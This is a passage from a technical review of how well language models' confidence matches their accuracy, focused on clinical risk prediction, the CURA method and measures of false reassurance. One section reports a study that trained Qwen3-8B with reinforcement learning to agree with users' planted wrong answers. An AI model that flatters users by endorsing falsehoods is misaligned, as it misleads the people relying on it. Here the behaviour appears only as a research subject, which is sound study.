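On average, stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. When the model chose a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was equivalent to 27 points. The researchers also asked whether the answer was correct and measured the probability of the token "true", which was 16 points higher. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed differences of 11, 22 and 8 points on the same three measures. This pattern is the opposite of sycophancy,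 the tendency of chat models to agree with their users.

The researchers had chosen these answers, so the effect comes from an answer's position in the conversation, not from the model's work in reaching it. They recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence, which lowered ECE in this test. But three quarters of the options were wrong, so almost anything that reduced confidence would have improved calibration. Math word problems without answer options provide better evidence. On these, the models' confidence in their own answers was 10 to 20 points higher, and ECE 8 to 14 points higher, than when the same answers appeared as the user's.

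The base models' stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, unlike their token probabilities. When they gave a percentage for each option, their average ECE was 39%, and it worsened to 61% after post-training with the chat template.

### Stated confidence after further fine-tuning

Hospitals and companies often fine-tune a model that has already had post-training. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one such model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on three separate tasks: 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, a set of chemistry questions, and instructions in Galician. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the model TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and asked for its confidence in each answer.

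The experiments tested FINCH, a method that adjusts the size of each training step. It is based on a proof that the harm one step can do to earlier abilities is bounded by roughly the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. FINCH divides a base learning rate by the square root of a running average of the loss, so training takes small steps while the material is new to the model and larger ones as the loss falls.

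The table shows changes on TruthfulQA relative to the starting model, in percentage points for accuracy and hundredths for the Brier score:

| Fine-tuning task | Method | Change in accuracy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | Standard | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| Invented authors | LoRA | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| Invented authors | FINCH | −2.6 | +9.1 |
| Galician | Standard | −7.8 | +6.2 |
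| Galician | LoRA | −10.7 | +12.7 |
| Galician | FINCH | −4.0 | +3.3 |
| Chemistry | Standard | −5.9 | +1.4 |
| Chemistry | LoRA | −0.6 | +5.2 |
| Chemistry | FINCH | +0.2 | +2.6 |

Lost knowledge, rather than greater confidence, could explain nearly all of the 14.7-point rise in Brier score under standard fine-tuning. If a model always states 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its error rate, so a 13.9-point fall in accuracy raises the score by 13.9 points with no change in confidence. Lost knowledge explains much less of the increase under FINCH, where accuracy fell by only 2.6 points but the Brier score rose by 9.1, and some of that rise probably reflects a change in stated confidence.

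After standard fine-tuning on chemistry, the Brier score rose much less than expected from the loss of accuracy, so stated confidence may have become more appropriate. FINCH did worse than standard fine-tuning on this measure, and LoRA did worse still.

All these results concern questions unrelated to the fine-tuning task. They show that fine-tuning can make a model less reliable on such questions, which matters if a hospital uses one model for several purposes. They leave open whether Prashant and colleagues' model was well calibrated on questions about the invented authors, a closer parallel to a model that predicts the outcome it was trained on.

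### Different training targets

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used reinforcement learning to make Qwen3-8B agree with users who were wrong. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. As a control, Sahoo fine-tuned a second copy for one pass over 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

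On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE of the token probabilities was 9.7% for the starting model, 9.9% for the control and 10.3% for the sycophantic version. The sycophantic version's increase of 0.6 points over the starting model was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), which is a much weaker result than the paper's title suggests.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, because the 95% interval for the starting model alone ran from 7.5% to 12.6%. But its results make an increase of 13 points, the average Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found with the plain prompt, very unlikely. The training may also have been too weak. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of the three conversations Sahoo sampled, and a penalty during training kept the model close to the original. Still, neither the control nor the sycophantic version supports the idea that any further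 training seriously damages calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* similarly found about as many improvements as deteriorations after fine-tuning.

Training can also target confidence directly. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (September 2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. The target for each question was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. They added LoRA adapters and a small output layer, and trained these to minimize the squared error between prediction and target. They held out whole topics for testing.

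Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation between the new output and accuracy was 0.73, with improvements for every model and dataset. Part of this gain may come from the change in measurement, since the first correlation uses a number the model wrote and the second uses the added output layer. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predictions are too high overall, since adding 20 points to every prediction would leave it unchanged.

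The trained models still missed many confident errors. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with its actual accuracy and 0.94 with its consistency, or how strongly its probabilities favored a single option. When the model consistently chose the same wrong answer, its predicted accuracy was often far too high. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. Yax and colleagues concluded that the models had learned how accurate they were on familiar questions but relied on consistency for unfamiliar ones.

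A clinical model with this limitation would be most likely to miss its own errors when patients differ from those in its training data. This kind of training also left the adapted networks unable to answer the questions themselves.

### Medical models compared with general ones

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, October 2026) compared three medical chat models with general ones on 200 real patient questions. Three commercial language models judged the answers, in part by rating the severity of overconfident assertions from 0 to 5. An overconfident assertion was defined as a firm medical claim with no qualification such as "may" or "possibly" nearby.

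| Medical model | General model | Medical training | Difference in overconfident assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B | Further pre-training on biomedical papers | +0.195 (p = 0.008) |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Phi-3.5-mini | Further pre-training and medical fine-tuning | +0.255 (p < 0.0001) |
| Med42-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Tuning on clinical instructions | −0.093 (p = 0.14) |

In one example, a patient asked whether a gel should have worked if the problem had been bacterial vaginosis. Mistral gave a cautious answer and recommended an evaluation. BioMistral stated twice that the gel was not recommended for genital warts, which the patient had never mentioned.

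Doshi suggests that biomedical papers teach a confident style and that clinical instruction data does not. Three pairs of models are too few to establish this, and the models in them differ in more than their medical training. OpenBioLLM and Phi-3.5-mini have different base models, and Med42 builds on Llama 3, not the later Llama 3.1. The differences are also small on a five-point scale, and the judges often disagreed about overconfidence. Their agreement on its severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

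These ratings describe wording and do not measure calibration, because a firm statement can be correct and Doshi did not compare the firmness of each claim with how often such claims were true.

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured calibration in medical models but did not compare each model before and after its medical training. They tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties. They mainly measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers, rather than by token probability or stated confidence. They had each model answer every question ten times, with the options in a different order, and treated more varied answers as a sign of lower confidence.

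The two biomedical models were not consistently better calibrated than the general ones, and they often seemed overconfident. OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate model on questions about procedures and operations, with 71.5% correct, but also had the worst calibration on them. A hospital therefore cannot assume that training a model on medical text improves its calibration.

### Model size and medical specialty

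Larger models tend to be better calibrated on medical questions. Bentegeac and colleagues found this among their nine models, and Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, found it within the GPT-5 family. They asked six commercial models from 2024 and 2025 to answer 2,000 MedMCQA questions and state their confidence:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
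|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7% |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the second worst calibrated. Some of the differences may reflect how each company's models use the 0-to-100 scale. Size also matters less for other measures of confidence. In Testoni and Calixto's experiments, the smallest model (three billion parameters) was the best at giving more consistent answers when it was right than when it was wrong, although it was poorly calibrated.

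Calibration also varied by specialty. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 4.1% for questions about skin to 14.1% for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues used only 100 questions per specialty, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of several points by chance. Chance alone probably does not explain the gap between the two extremes, but the ranking of the specialties in between is uncertain. The researchers also did not control for question difficulty.

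### From examination questions to predicted risk

An examination question has a correct answer, so a model with enough medical knowledge could give it with complete confidence every time. A note on a patient being discharged does not settle whether that patient will die within a week, so even the best possible model would have to leave some probability on both outcomes. Examination results therefore show whether a model's confidence reflects gaps in its knowledge, but not whether it can estimate a risk that remains after it has used everything in the note.

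ECE values are also not comparable across these tasks. An ECE of 6% is a good result on MedMCQA, where models get 10% to 15% of the answers wrong. For death within a week of discharge in the MIMIC-IV records, a model that predicted no risk for anyone would have an ECE of only 0.88%, even though it would miss every patient who died.

Stated confidence can also be too coarse to distinguish low risks. Bentegeac and colleagues found that models stated their confidence in multiples of five. If a model rounded its confidence in survival this way, patients with 0.1%, 1% and 2% risks of death would all get 100%. Patient conversations can reveal reassuring language that might delay care, but Doshi's data include no outcomes, so they cannot show how often such reassurance was false.

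Token probability is more relevant, because a model such as Lang1 produces its predicted risk as the probability of an answer option. But Lang1 was fine-tuned with cross-entropy on what happened to patients, while chat models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The loss of calibration in chat models is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning on outcomes will also harm calibration. If a hospital starts with an overconfident chat model, fine-tuning it on enough recorded outcomes could even improve its calibration.

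## Evidence from hospital notes

Wang and colleagues began their *CURA* paper by claiming that fine-tuning often worsens overconfidence. They then fine-tuned three clinical language models on hospital notes and tested a correction. Before the correction, the models' probabilities were badly miscalibrated. But the published scores imply that the models overestimated risk on average, and the study didn't compare them with models that hadn't been fine-tuned.

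### Data and fine-tuning

The notes are discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Event rate | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | about 323,000 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | about 323,000 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | about 142,000 |
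| More than 24 hours in intensive care | 2.50% | about 142,000 |
| Discharge within 12 hours of admission | 0.74% | about 142,000 |

Clinicians write discharge summaries after the patient has left, so they already know the last three outcomes, and only the first two tasks are forecasts. Wang and colleagues excluded stays with a summary written during or after a death in hospital, because those notes mainly describe the death. The models ranked patients surprisingly poorly on the last three tasks, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.69, even though the notes summarize the whole stay. For deaths after discharge, the AUROCs were between 0.85 and 0.89.

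The three language models were BioGPT, a 347-million-parameter model trained on abstracts of biomedical papers, and two smaller BERT models, ClinicalBERT and BioClinicalBERT. Wang and colleagues added a linear classifier to each and trained the whole network for five passes through the notes, with class-weighted cross-entropy and no early stopping.

They then froze the network and replaced the linear classifier with 32 small neural networks, called heads. Each head computes a risk from the frozen network's summary of the note, and the model's prediction is the average of the 32 risks. *CURA* changes only the loss for training these heads. The comparison methods use the same fine-tuned networks.

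### The two added loss terms

The baseline trains the heads with class-weighted cross-entropy. *CURA* adds two terms to this loss, one for individual patients and one for groups of similar patients.

The individual term uses a measure of uncertainty, u, which depends only on the predicted risk p:

u = [−p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] / ln(2)

Uncertainty is 1 at a predicted risk of 50%, 0.47 at 10%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.01 at 0.1%. Let a be the probability the model gave to what actually happened, which is p for a patient who had the event and 1 − p for anyone else. The added term is

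L_ind = 0.5 × average of [−(1 − a) ln(u) − a ln(1 − u)]

It penalizes a model for being certain and wrong. If a patient dies, the expression in brackets is 4.5 when the predicted risk was 0.1% and 0.7 when it was 10%.

Unlike cross-entropy, this term is not a proper score. Suppose a group of patients has a true risk of 1%. If the model predicts 1%, it assigns an average probability of about 2% to the outcome that does not happen, but its uncertainty is 8%. Predicting a lower risk reduces this mismatch. The table shows which prediction gives the lowest expected loss for these patients. Wang and colleagues do not state their class weights, so the weight of 10 is only an example.

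| Loss | Best prediction for a true risk of 1% |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1% |
| L_ind alone | 0.06% |
| Cross-entropy + L_ind | 0.2% |
| Cross-entropy with a class weight of 10 | 9% |
| Cross-entropy with a class weight of 10 + L_ind | 2% |

Used alone, the individual term would make low risks much too low. Class weights make them too high, so combining the two can bring predictions closer to the truth, and part of *CURA*'s benefit may come from undoing the class weighting. When the outcome is rare, a model could minimize L_ind trivially by predicting a risk close to zero for everyone. Wang and colleagues warn instead that the trivial solution is to predict 50% for everyone, but the formula gives an infinite loss at 50%.

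The second term compares each patient with similar ones. For every patient, the software finds the K training patients with the most similar summaries in the frozen network, where K is 200 for deaths after discharge and 100 for the other outcomes. The share of these neighbors who had the event is the neighborhood risk, q. The term is

L_coh = average of [w × cross-entropy between p and q]

where w is 0.01 times the uncertainty of q. It pulls each prediction toward the neighborhood risk, most strongly where the neighbors had mixed outcomes.

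Wang and colleagues show that adding this term to cross-entropy has the same effect as replacing the patient's label y, which is 1 or 0, with

t = (y + wq) / (1 + w)

This is a very mild form of label smoothing that depends on the patient. If a patient died and 5% of the neighbors had the event, the label drops from 1 to 0.997. No label moves by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

A possible weakness is that the neighborhoods come from a network already trained on the same patients' outcomes. If the network memorized some of the deaths, it may have moved those patients close together. Their neighborhood risk would then reflect this memorization rather than the risk of patients with similar notes.

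### Results and ablation

Wang and colleagues compared *CURA* with the baseline and two standard methods, a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. The deep ensemble trains five sets of heads from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random half of the units in the heads, repeats this ten times for each patient and averages the results.

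They also measured the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, analysts sort patients from most to least certain prediction, find the error rate among the most certain 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and average these rates. A low AURC means the model's errors are among its uncertain predictions. This matters if a hospital lets the model handle confident cases and sends the rest to clinicians. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) also studied this approach for predicting death from MIMIC-III text.

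The table below shows BioGPT's scores for predicting death within seven days. The two rows with a single added term are an ablation, which tests the parts of a method separately.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | NLL | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.852 | 0.032 | 0.120 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.856 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.007 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.862 | 0.034 | 0.127 | 0.009 |
| Baseline + L_coh | 0.851 | 0.023 | 0.118 | 0.007 |
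| Baseline + L_ind | 0.892 | 0.019 | 0.077 | 0.003 |
| *CURA* (both terms) | 0.892 | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.002 |

*CURA* cut the Brier score by about half and NLL by more than a third. It had the lowest Brier score, NLL and AURC in all 15 combinations of language model and outcome. The ensemble and dropout made little difference, probably because every prediction they average comes from training on the same weighted loss. Averaging reduces random variation between heads but not errors they all share.

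The individual term accounted for nearly all of the improvement in NLL and all of the increase in AUROC. The neighborhood term mainly lowered the Brier score, from 0.032 to 0.023 when used alone. It is not obvious why such a small change to the labels had such a large effect.

The two BERT models improved less. *CURA* lowered the Brier score for death within seven days from 0.068 to 0.056 for BioClinicalBERT and from 0.073 to 0.064 for ClinicalBERT, and it barely changed their AUROC. However, the method takes little computing time. Training the heads for BioGPT took 0.94 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.03 hours for the baseline and 4.43 for the ensemble.

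### Comparison with the event rate

Raw Brier scores and NLL depend on the event rate, so a simple check is to compare a model with a constant forecast that gives every patient that rate. *Cardio-respiratory deep learning model to predict hospital admission* includes this check. In that study, 27.1% of patients were admitted, so a constant forecast would have scored 0.198 on the Brier score, while the model scored 0.161.

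Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their event rates are enough to calculate it. For an event rate r, the constant forecast has an expected Brier score of r(1 − r) and an expected NLL of −r ln(r) − (1 − r) ln(1 − r). The results for BioGPT are:

| Outcome | Brier: constant | Brier: baseline | Brier: *CURA* | NLL: constant | NLL: baseline | NLL: *CURA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
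| Death within 7 days | 0.0087 | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.120 | 0.075 |
| Death within 30 days | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.130 | 0.231 | 0.146 |
| Death in hospital | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.087 | 0.175 | 0.124 |
| Over 24 hours in intensive care | 0.024 | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.117 | 0.350 | 0.288 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.0073 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.085 | 0.056 |

The constant forecast beats both the baseline and *CURA* on both measures for every outcome. The two BERT models do even worse. With ClinicalBERT, for example, *CURA*'s NLL for death in hospital was 0.419, almost five times that of the constant forecast. For two of the outcomes, Wang and colleagues also tried other weights for the added terms, but none beat the constant forecast.

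A calibrated model that ranks patients better than chance has a lower expected Brier score and NLL than the constant forecast, which gives every patient the same probability. The amount by which a model scores worse than the constant forecast is therefore a minimum estimate of its miscalibration. For death within seven days, miscalibration accounts for at least 0.070 of the baseline's NLL of 0.120, and at least 0.025 of *CURA*'s 0.075.

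*CURA* looks better when measured by AURC. A model that predicts survival for everyone and ranks patients at random has an AURC about equal to the event rate, which is 0.009 for death within seven days. The baseline scored 0.008, hardly better, while *CURA* scored 0.002. *CURA* was much better than the baseline at identifying patients for whom its yes-or-no answer was reliable, even though its probabilities were still poor.

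These calculations assume that the Brier score is the squared error of the predicted risk, that NLL uses natural logarithms, and that neither includes class weights. Wang and colleagues do not state these conventions, although they use natural logarithms for uncertainty. Some researchers add the squared errors for the event and its absence, which doubles the Brier score. With that convention, or with base-2 logarithms for NLL, the constant forecast would still beat the BioGPT baseline on all five outcomes. The result for *CURA* depends more on these conventions, because *CURA* would beat the constant forecast on four outcomes with the doubled Brier score and on three with base-2 logarithms.

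The test data appear to have kept the natural event rates. Wang and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is about equal to the event rate when a model ranks patients at random. The BioGPT baseline scored only 0.027 on death in hospital. With balanced test data, any model that ranked patients better than chance would have scored at least 0.5.

### Too high or too low?

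The Brier score doesn't normally show whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk, but when an event is rare, a high score can show the direction of the average error. Only 0.88% of patients died within seven days, and the squared error for each of them is at most 1, so they account for at most 0.0088 of the baseline's score of 0.032. At least 0.023 must come from survivors, for whom the squared error is p², where p is the predicted risk. Since p² is never larger than p, the average predicted risk must have been at least 2.3%, more than two and a half times the event rate.

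By the same argument, the BioGPT baseline and both BERT baselines overestimated risk on average for all five outcomes. ClinicalBERT's average predicted risk of death in hospital must have been at least 15%, compared with an event rate of 1.71%. Class weighting would produce this kind of error. *Predictive machine learning model for 30-day hospital readmissions* similarly reports that calibration worsened when the developers balanced their data with SMOTE.

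The argument relies on the undoubled Brier score. It also does not show whether *CURA* overestimated or underestimated risk on average with BioGPT, except for stays in intensive care, where *CURA* still overestimated it.

A model can overestimate risk on average and still produce falsely reassuring predictions. For example, it could assign a risk near 100% to 3% of patients and a risk near zero to everyone else. Its average would be too high, but its predictions would be falsely reassuring for every patient in the larger group who later died. Wang and colleagues measured such cases separately with a false reassurance rate, which was lowest for *CURA* on four of the five outcomes.

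The baseline's predictions about death within seven days were heavily concentrated near zero uncertainty, which the researchers described as severe overconfidence. In *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know*, Miller quotes Wang making the same point about the original models.

But most predictions should have low uncertainty when an event is this rare. A model that correctly gave every patient a risk of 0.88% would have an uncertainty of 0.07 for all of them. A better model would identify many patients at even lower risk, and their uncertainty would be closer to zero. The concentration near zero shows overconfidence only if more of these patients die than the model predicted.

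Uncertainty is also the same for a predicted risk of 1% as for one of 99% (0.08 in both cases), so the bar near zero includes confident predictions of both low and high risk. *CURA* moved some predictions from that bar to moderate or high uncertainty, which could mean that it raised risks that had been too low, lowered risks that had been too high, or both. Given the baseline's high average, many of the corrected predictions may have been false alarms.

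Wang and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of predictions at each level of uncertainty, and *CURA* was generally more accurate than the other methods. The plot resembles a reliability diagram, but higher accuracy does not necessarily mean better calibration. At an uncertainty of 0.47, the model is 90% confident, so a calibrated model should be right 90% of the time, not more. The plot also groups predicted risks of 10% with those of 90%, which have the same uncertainty.

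The study includes neither a reliability diagram with predicted risk on the horizontal axis nor the calibration slope and intercept. Either would settle most of these questions. The study also does not compare *CURA* with temperature scaling or Platt scaling. If class weighting caused most of the error, Platt scaling might have corrected it with two parameters fitted to held-out patients.

### Comparing models with and without fine-tuning

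All of Wang and colleagues' methods started from fine-tuned networks, so their results cannot support or refute the claim that fine-tuning harms calibration. They could have tested it by training the same heads on both the original pre-trained network and the fine-tuned one.

Alba, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundational Capabilities of Large Language Models in Predicting Postoperative Risks*, had already made a similar comparison, but of how well the models ranked patients by risk. They used the same three language models to predict six complications, including death within 30 days, from notes written before 84,875 operations in St. Louis. The notes described the planned procedure in an average of nine words. Charles Alba and Chenyang Lu co-wrote both this paper and *CURA*.

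In the study's standard method, XGBoost made predictions from the network's summary of each note. The researchers tried this with the original networks, networks trained further on the surgical notes alone, and networks also trained on the outcomes. Further training on the notes raised the AUROC by up to 3.2 percentage points, and adding outcomes raised it by up to another 1.8 points. Training one network on all six outcomes together worked best.

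This design is well suited to testing how fine-tuning affects calibration, because the same kind of classifier makes the predictions before and after fine-tuning. But Alba and colleagues mainly compared AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve. For the best models, they also reported accuracy, sensitivity and other measures of yes-or-no decisions. None of these measures shows whether the predicted risks matched how often the outcomes occurred.

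Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, predicted death in hospital from notes written in the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used ClinicalModernBERT, a newer clinical language model that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. In one version they froze the language model and fitted a logistic regression to its outputs. In the other they fine-tuned the whole network with cross-entropy. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.876, but they reported calibration only for the fine-tuned version.

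### A fine-tuned model with high risks

Those calibration results are still informative because Bakumenko and colleagues reported the slope and intercept that are missing from *CURA*. They trained on 10,978 stays in MIMIC-III and tested on 2,448, of which about 11% ended in death. They also fitted a correction on a separate validation set using isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted risk with an observed death rate and never reverses the order of two patients' risks.

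| Measure | Fine-tuned notes model | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.876 | 0.873 |
| Brier score | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Calibration slope | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | −1.47 | −0.12 |

A constant forecast of 11% would have a Brier score of 0.098. The uncorrected model ranked patients well but scored slightly worse than this because its predicted odds of death were about 4.3 times too high, based on the intercept. The slope was close to 1, so the predictions were only slightly too extreme.

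The yes-or-no results also suggest that the model overestimated risk. Of the patients with a predicted risk of death of at least 50%, only 37% died. The model missed a third of the deaths at that threshold, but most hospitals would use a far lower threshold to rule out danger.

This pattern looks like the effect of class weighting, but Bakumenko and colleagues describe the training loss only as cross-entropy and do not mention weights, so the cause is uncertain. Overly large logits would instead produce a calibration slope well below 1.

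Bakumenko and colleagues also combined the notes model with a second network that used vital signs, feeding the logits of both into a logistic regression that produced the final risk. The combined model had an AUROC of 0.891, a Brier score of 0.067 and a slope of 0.98 without further correction. The logistic regression learned its own intercept from the validation data, so it could remove the upward shift in the notes model.

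The study's ECE values are harder to interpret. The combined model had an ECE of 13.3%, which does not fit its good slope and intercept. Bakumenko and colleagues also grouped the test patients by whether the two networks' predicted risks were both below 50%, both above 50%, or on opposite sides of it. The average predicted risk was 4.4% in the first group, where 3.8% of patients died, 67.4% in the second, where 66.9% died, and 31.1% in the third, where 27.9% died. The weighted average gap between predicted risk and death rate is only one percentage point. Smaller bins would give a higher ECE, but chance variation would not add twelve points.

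*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles (2026)* shows that one system can have different calibration errors in different hospitals. The system combines a language model with a conventional machine-learning model to estimate a child's risk of appendicitis. On patients from Regensburg, it ranked children by risk very well, but its calibration intercept was −2.94 and its slope 1.11, so the predicted odds were almost 20 times too high. On patients from Düsseldorf, the intercept was −0.06 but the slope only 0.51, so the predicted risks were about right on average but far too extreme.

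Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, cut the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.046 in Regensburg but only from 0.150 to 0.140 in Düsseldorf. It left the ranking unchanged in both. The system is not a fine-tuned clinical language model, so these results are not evidence about the effects of fine-tuning, but they do show that a developer cannot infer the direction of the error from tests at another hospital.

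### Confident errors without fine-tuning

A general chat model can make confident errors about hospital patients without being fine-tuned on outcomes. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care and asked whether the patient was at high risk of dying in hospital. The patients had acute kidney failure, and their records came from the MIMIC-III database. Of 4,714 admissions, 19.3% ended in death, but the researchers discarded most survivors to create a balanced set of 1,354.

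GPT-4o answered "yes" for 93% of the patients who died and 87% of those who survived. Its overall accuracy was 53%, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing on balanced data.

To measure uncertainty, Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues used conformal prediction. Instead of correcting a model's probabilities, this method turns each prediction into a set of plausible outcomes:

1. For each patient, they asked GPT-4o the same question 30 times and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
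2. For half of the patients, they calculated a score equal to one minus the probability of the true outcome. A high score means that the outcome surprised the model.
3. They used these scores to set a threshold that about 90% of them did not exceed.
4. For each remaining patient, they kept every outcome with a score below the threshold.

The result is a set that contains death, survival or both. If new patients resemble those in step 2, the sets will include the true outcome for at least 90% of patients on average. A set with both outcomes is always correct but doesn't help a clinician, so the method can meet its target by returning many such sets. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so error rates can differ greatly between patients who die and those who survive.

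That happened here. The sets included the true outcome for 90.4% of patients overall, but for 99.7% of those who died and only 81.1% of survivors. No set was empty, so the full breakdown follows from the published figures:

| Outcomes in the set | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true outcome | 45.5% | 1.2% |
| Both outcomes | 54.2% | 79.9% |
| Only the wrong outcome | 0.3% | 18.9% |

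When a survivor's prediction set contained a single outcome, that outcome was almost always death. In the balanced sample, 29% of the patients with only "death" in their set survived. With the original death rate of 19.3%, this share would rise to about 63%, and the sets would include the true outcome for only about 85% of patients, below the target. The method very rarely predicted survival alone, and about one patient in the test half died after such a prediction.

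The wording of the question probably explains some of these errors. GPT-4o was instructed to answer "yes" if the note suggested that the patient was at risk of dying in hospital. "Yes" is a reasonable answer for many intensive care patients with kidney failure who go on to survive. The probability of "yes" is therefore not a predicted risk of death, and comparing it with outcomes exaggerates the model's overconfidence.

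Notes with conflicting signs also caused errors. The notes of survivors whom GPT-4o misclassified averaged 1,812 tokens, compared with 922 for survivors it classified correctly. The longer notes often listed severe diagnoses and intensive treatments, but mentioned improvement only briefly or with qualifications. The notes of the few patients whose deaths GPT-4o failed to predict were short, averaging 461 tokens.

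The study shows that a model can be confidently wrong about hospital outcomes without being fine-tuned on them. However, GPT-4o had gone through the post-training that makes chat models overconfident on examination questions. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on medical data to make predictions more reliable, but they did not test a fine-tuned model on the same patients. The common claim about calibration would imply that such fine-tuning makes predictions less reliable.

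*ViSTA (2026)* provides some support for that suggestion. It compares language models that predict clinical outcomes from series of measurements, before and after training on clinical data. Brier scores were lower after training at every model size and for both outcomes. The paper's explanation is that a model without this training has never learned how common the outcome is, so its bias toward one answer can produce extreme probabilities.

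These models take measurements as input rather than notes, and a lower Brier score can come from better ranking as well as better calibration. But the comparison covers models before and after training on patient data, which *CURA* does not do, and the training made the probabilities more accurate overall.

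## Measuring false reassurance in high-risk patients

The Brier score and NLL average over all patients, so they do not show how often a model gives a low-risk rating to a patient who then dies. These cases deserve a separate count because they are harder to catch than false alarms. If a model wrongly flags a patient, a clinician looks at the chart and can correct the mistake. This check takes time, and if the clinician misses the error, the patient may face anxiety, unnecessary tests and overtreatment, which *Beyond accuracy* (Habibzadeh, 2026) lists as harms of false positives. A confident low-risk error gives clinicians no prompt to check the chart, so nobody may notice it until the patient deteriorates.

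A hospital might even deliberately skip clinician review when the model is confident. Miller describes a use of *CURA* in which predictions with low uncertainty go to automatic triage and clinicians review the uncertain ones.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, estimated what would happen in breast screening if radiologists did not read the mammograms that a model scored as low risk. They used Mirai, a deep-learning model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year, to score 114,229 mammograms that radiologists had already read. Skipping the radiologist for every mammogram with a score of 0.20 or lower would have cut the number to read by 75%, but 223 of the skipped mammograms came from patients with cancer. Radiologists had recalled 141 of these patients (63%) for further tests and missed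 the other 82.

### Two rates for the same deaths

In diagnostic testing, the classical false reassurance rate is the share of patients with a negative result who have the disease. It equals one minus the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative results that are correct. *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making* uses a more common name for it, the false omission rate.

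Wang and colleagues defined "false reassurance rate" differently, as the share of patients with the event who fall into a safe region. A patient is in this region if their predicted risk and uncertainty are both below 0.1, where uncertainty is the 0-to-1 score described in the previous section.

The two rates can differ by a factor of 100. Take 100,000 discharged patients, of whom 880 die within a week:

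| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the safe region | 200 | 89,800 | 90,000 |
| Outside it | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |
| Total | 880 | 99,120 | 100,000 |

The false omission rate is 200/90,000, or 0.22%. *CURA*'s false reassurance rate is 200/880, or 22.7%. A clinician who sees a reassuring prediction needs the false omission rate, which is the patient's chance of dying anyway. *CURA*'s rate is the share of deaths that followed a reassuring prediction, which is what a safety team needs when it reviews those deaths. Van Calster and colleagues consider predictive values more relevant to patient care than sensitivity, since nobody knows the outcome when the model makes its prediction.

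When the event is rare, almost any model looks safe by its false omission rate. If the hospital picked 90,000 of these patients at random, about 792 of them would die, and the NPV would still be 99.1%. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* describes the same problem with sensors that detect falls, which typically have an NPV above 99% because falls are rare. *CURA*'s rate would be 90% under random selection, which is clearly a poor result. But the model in the table lowers both rates by the same factor of about four compared with random selection. Each rate can be calculated from the other if the size of the safe region and the event rate are known.

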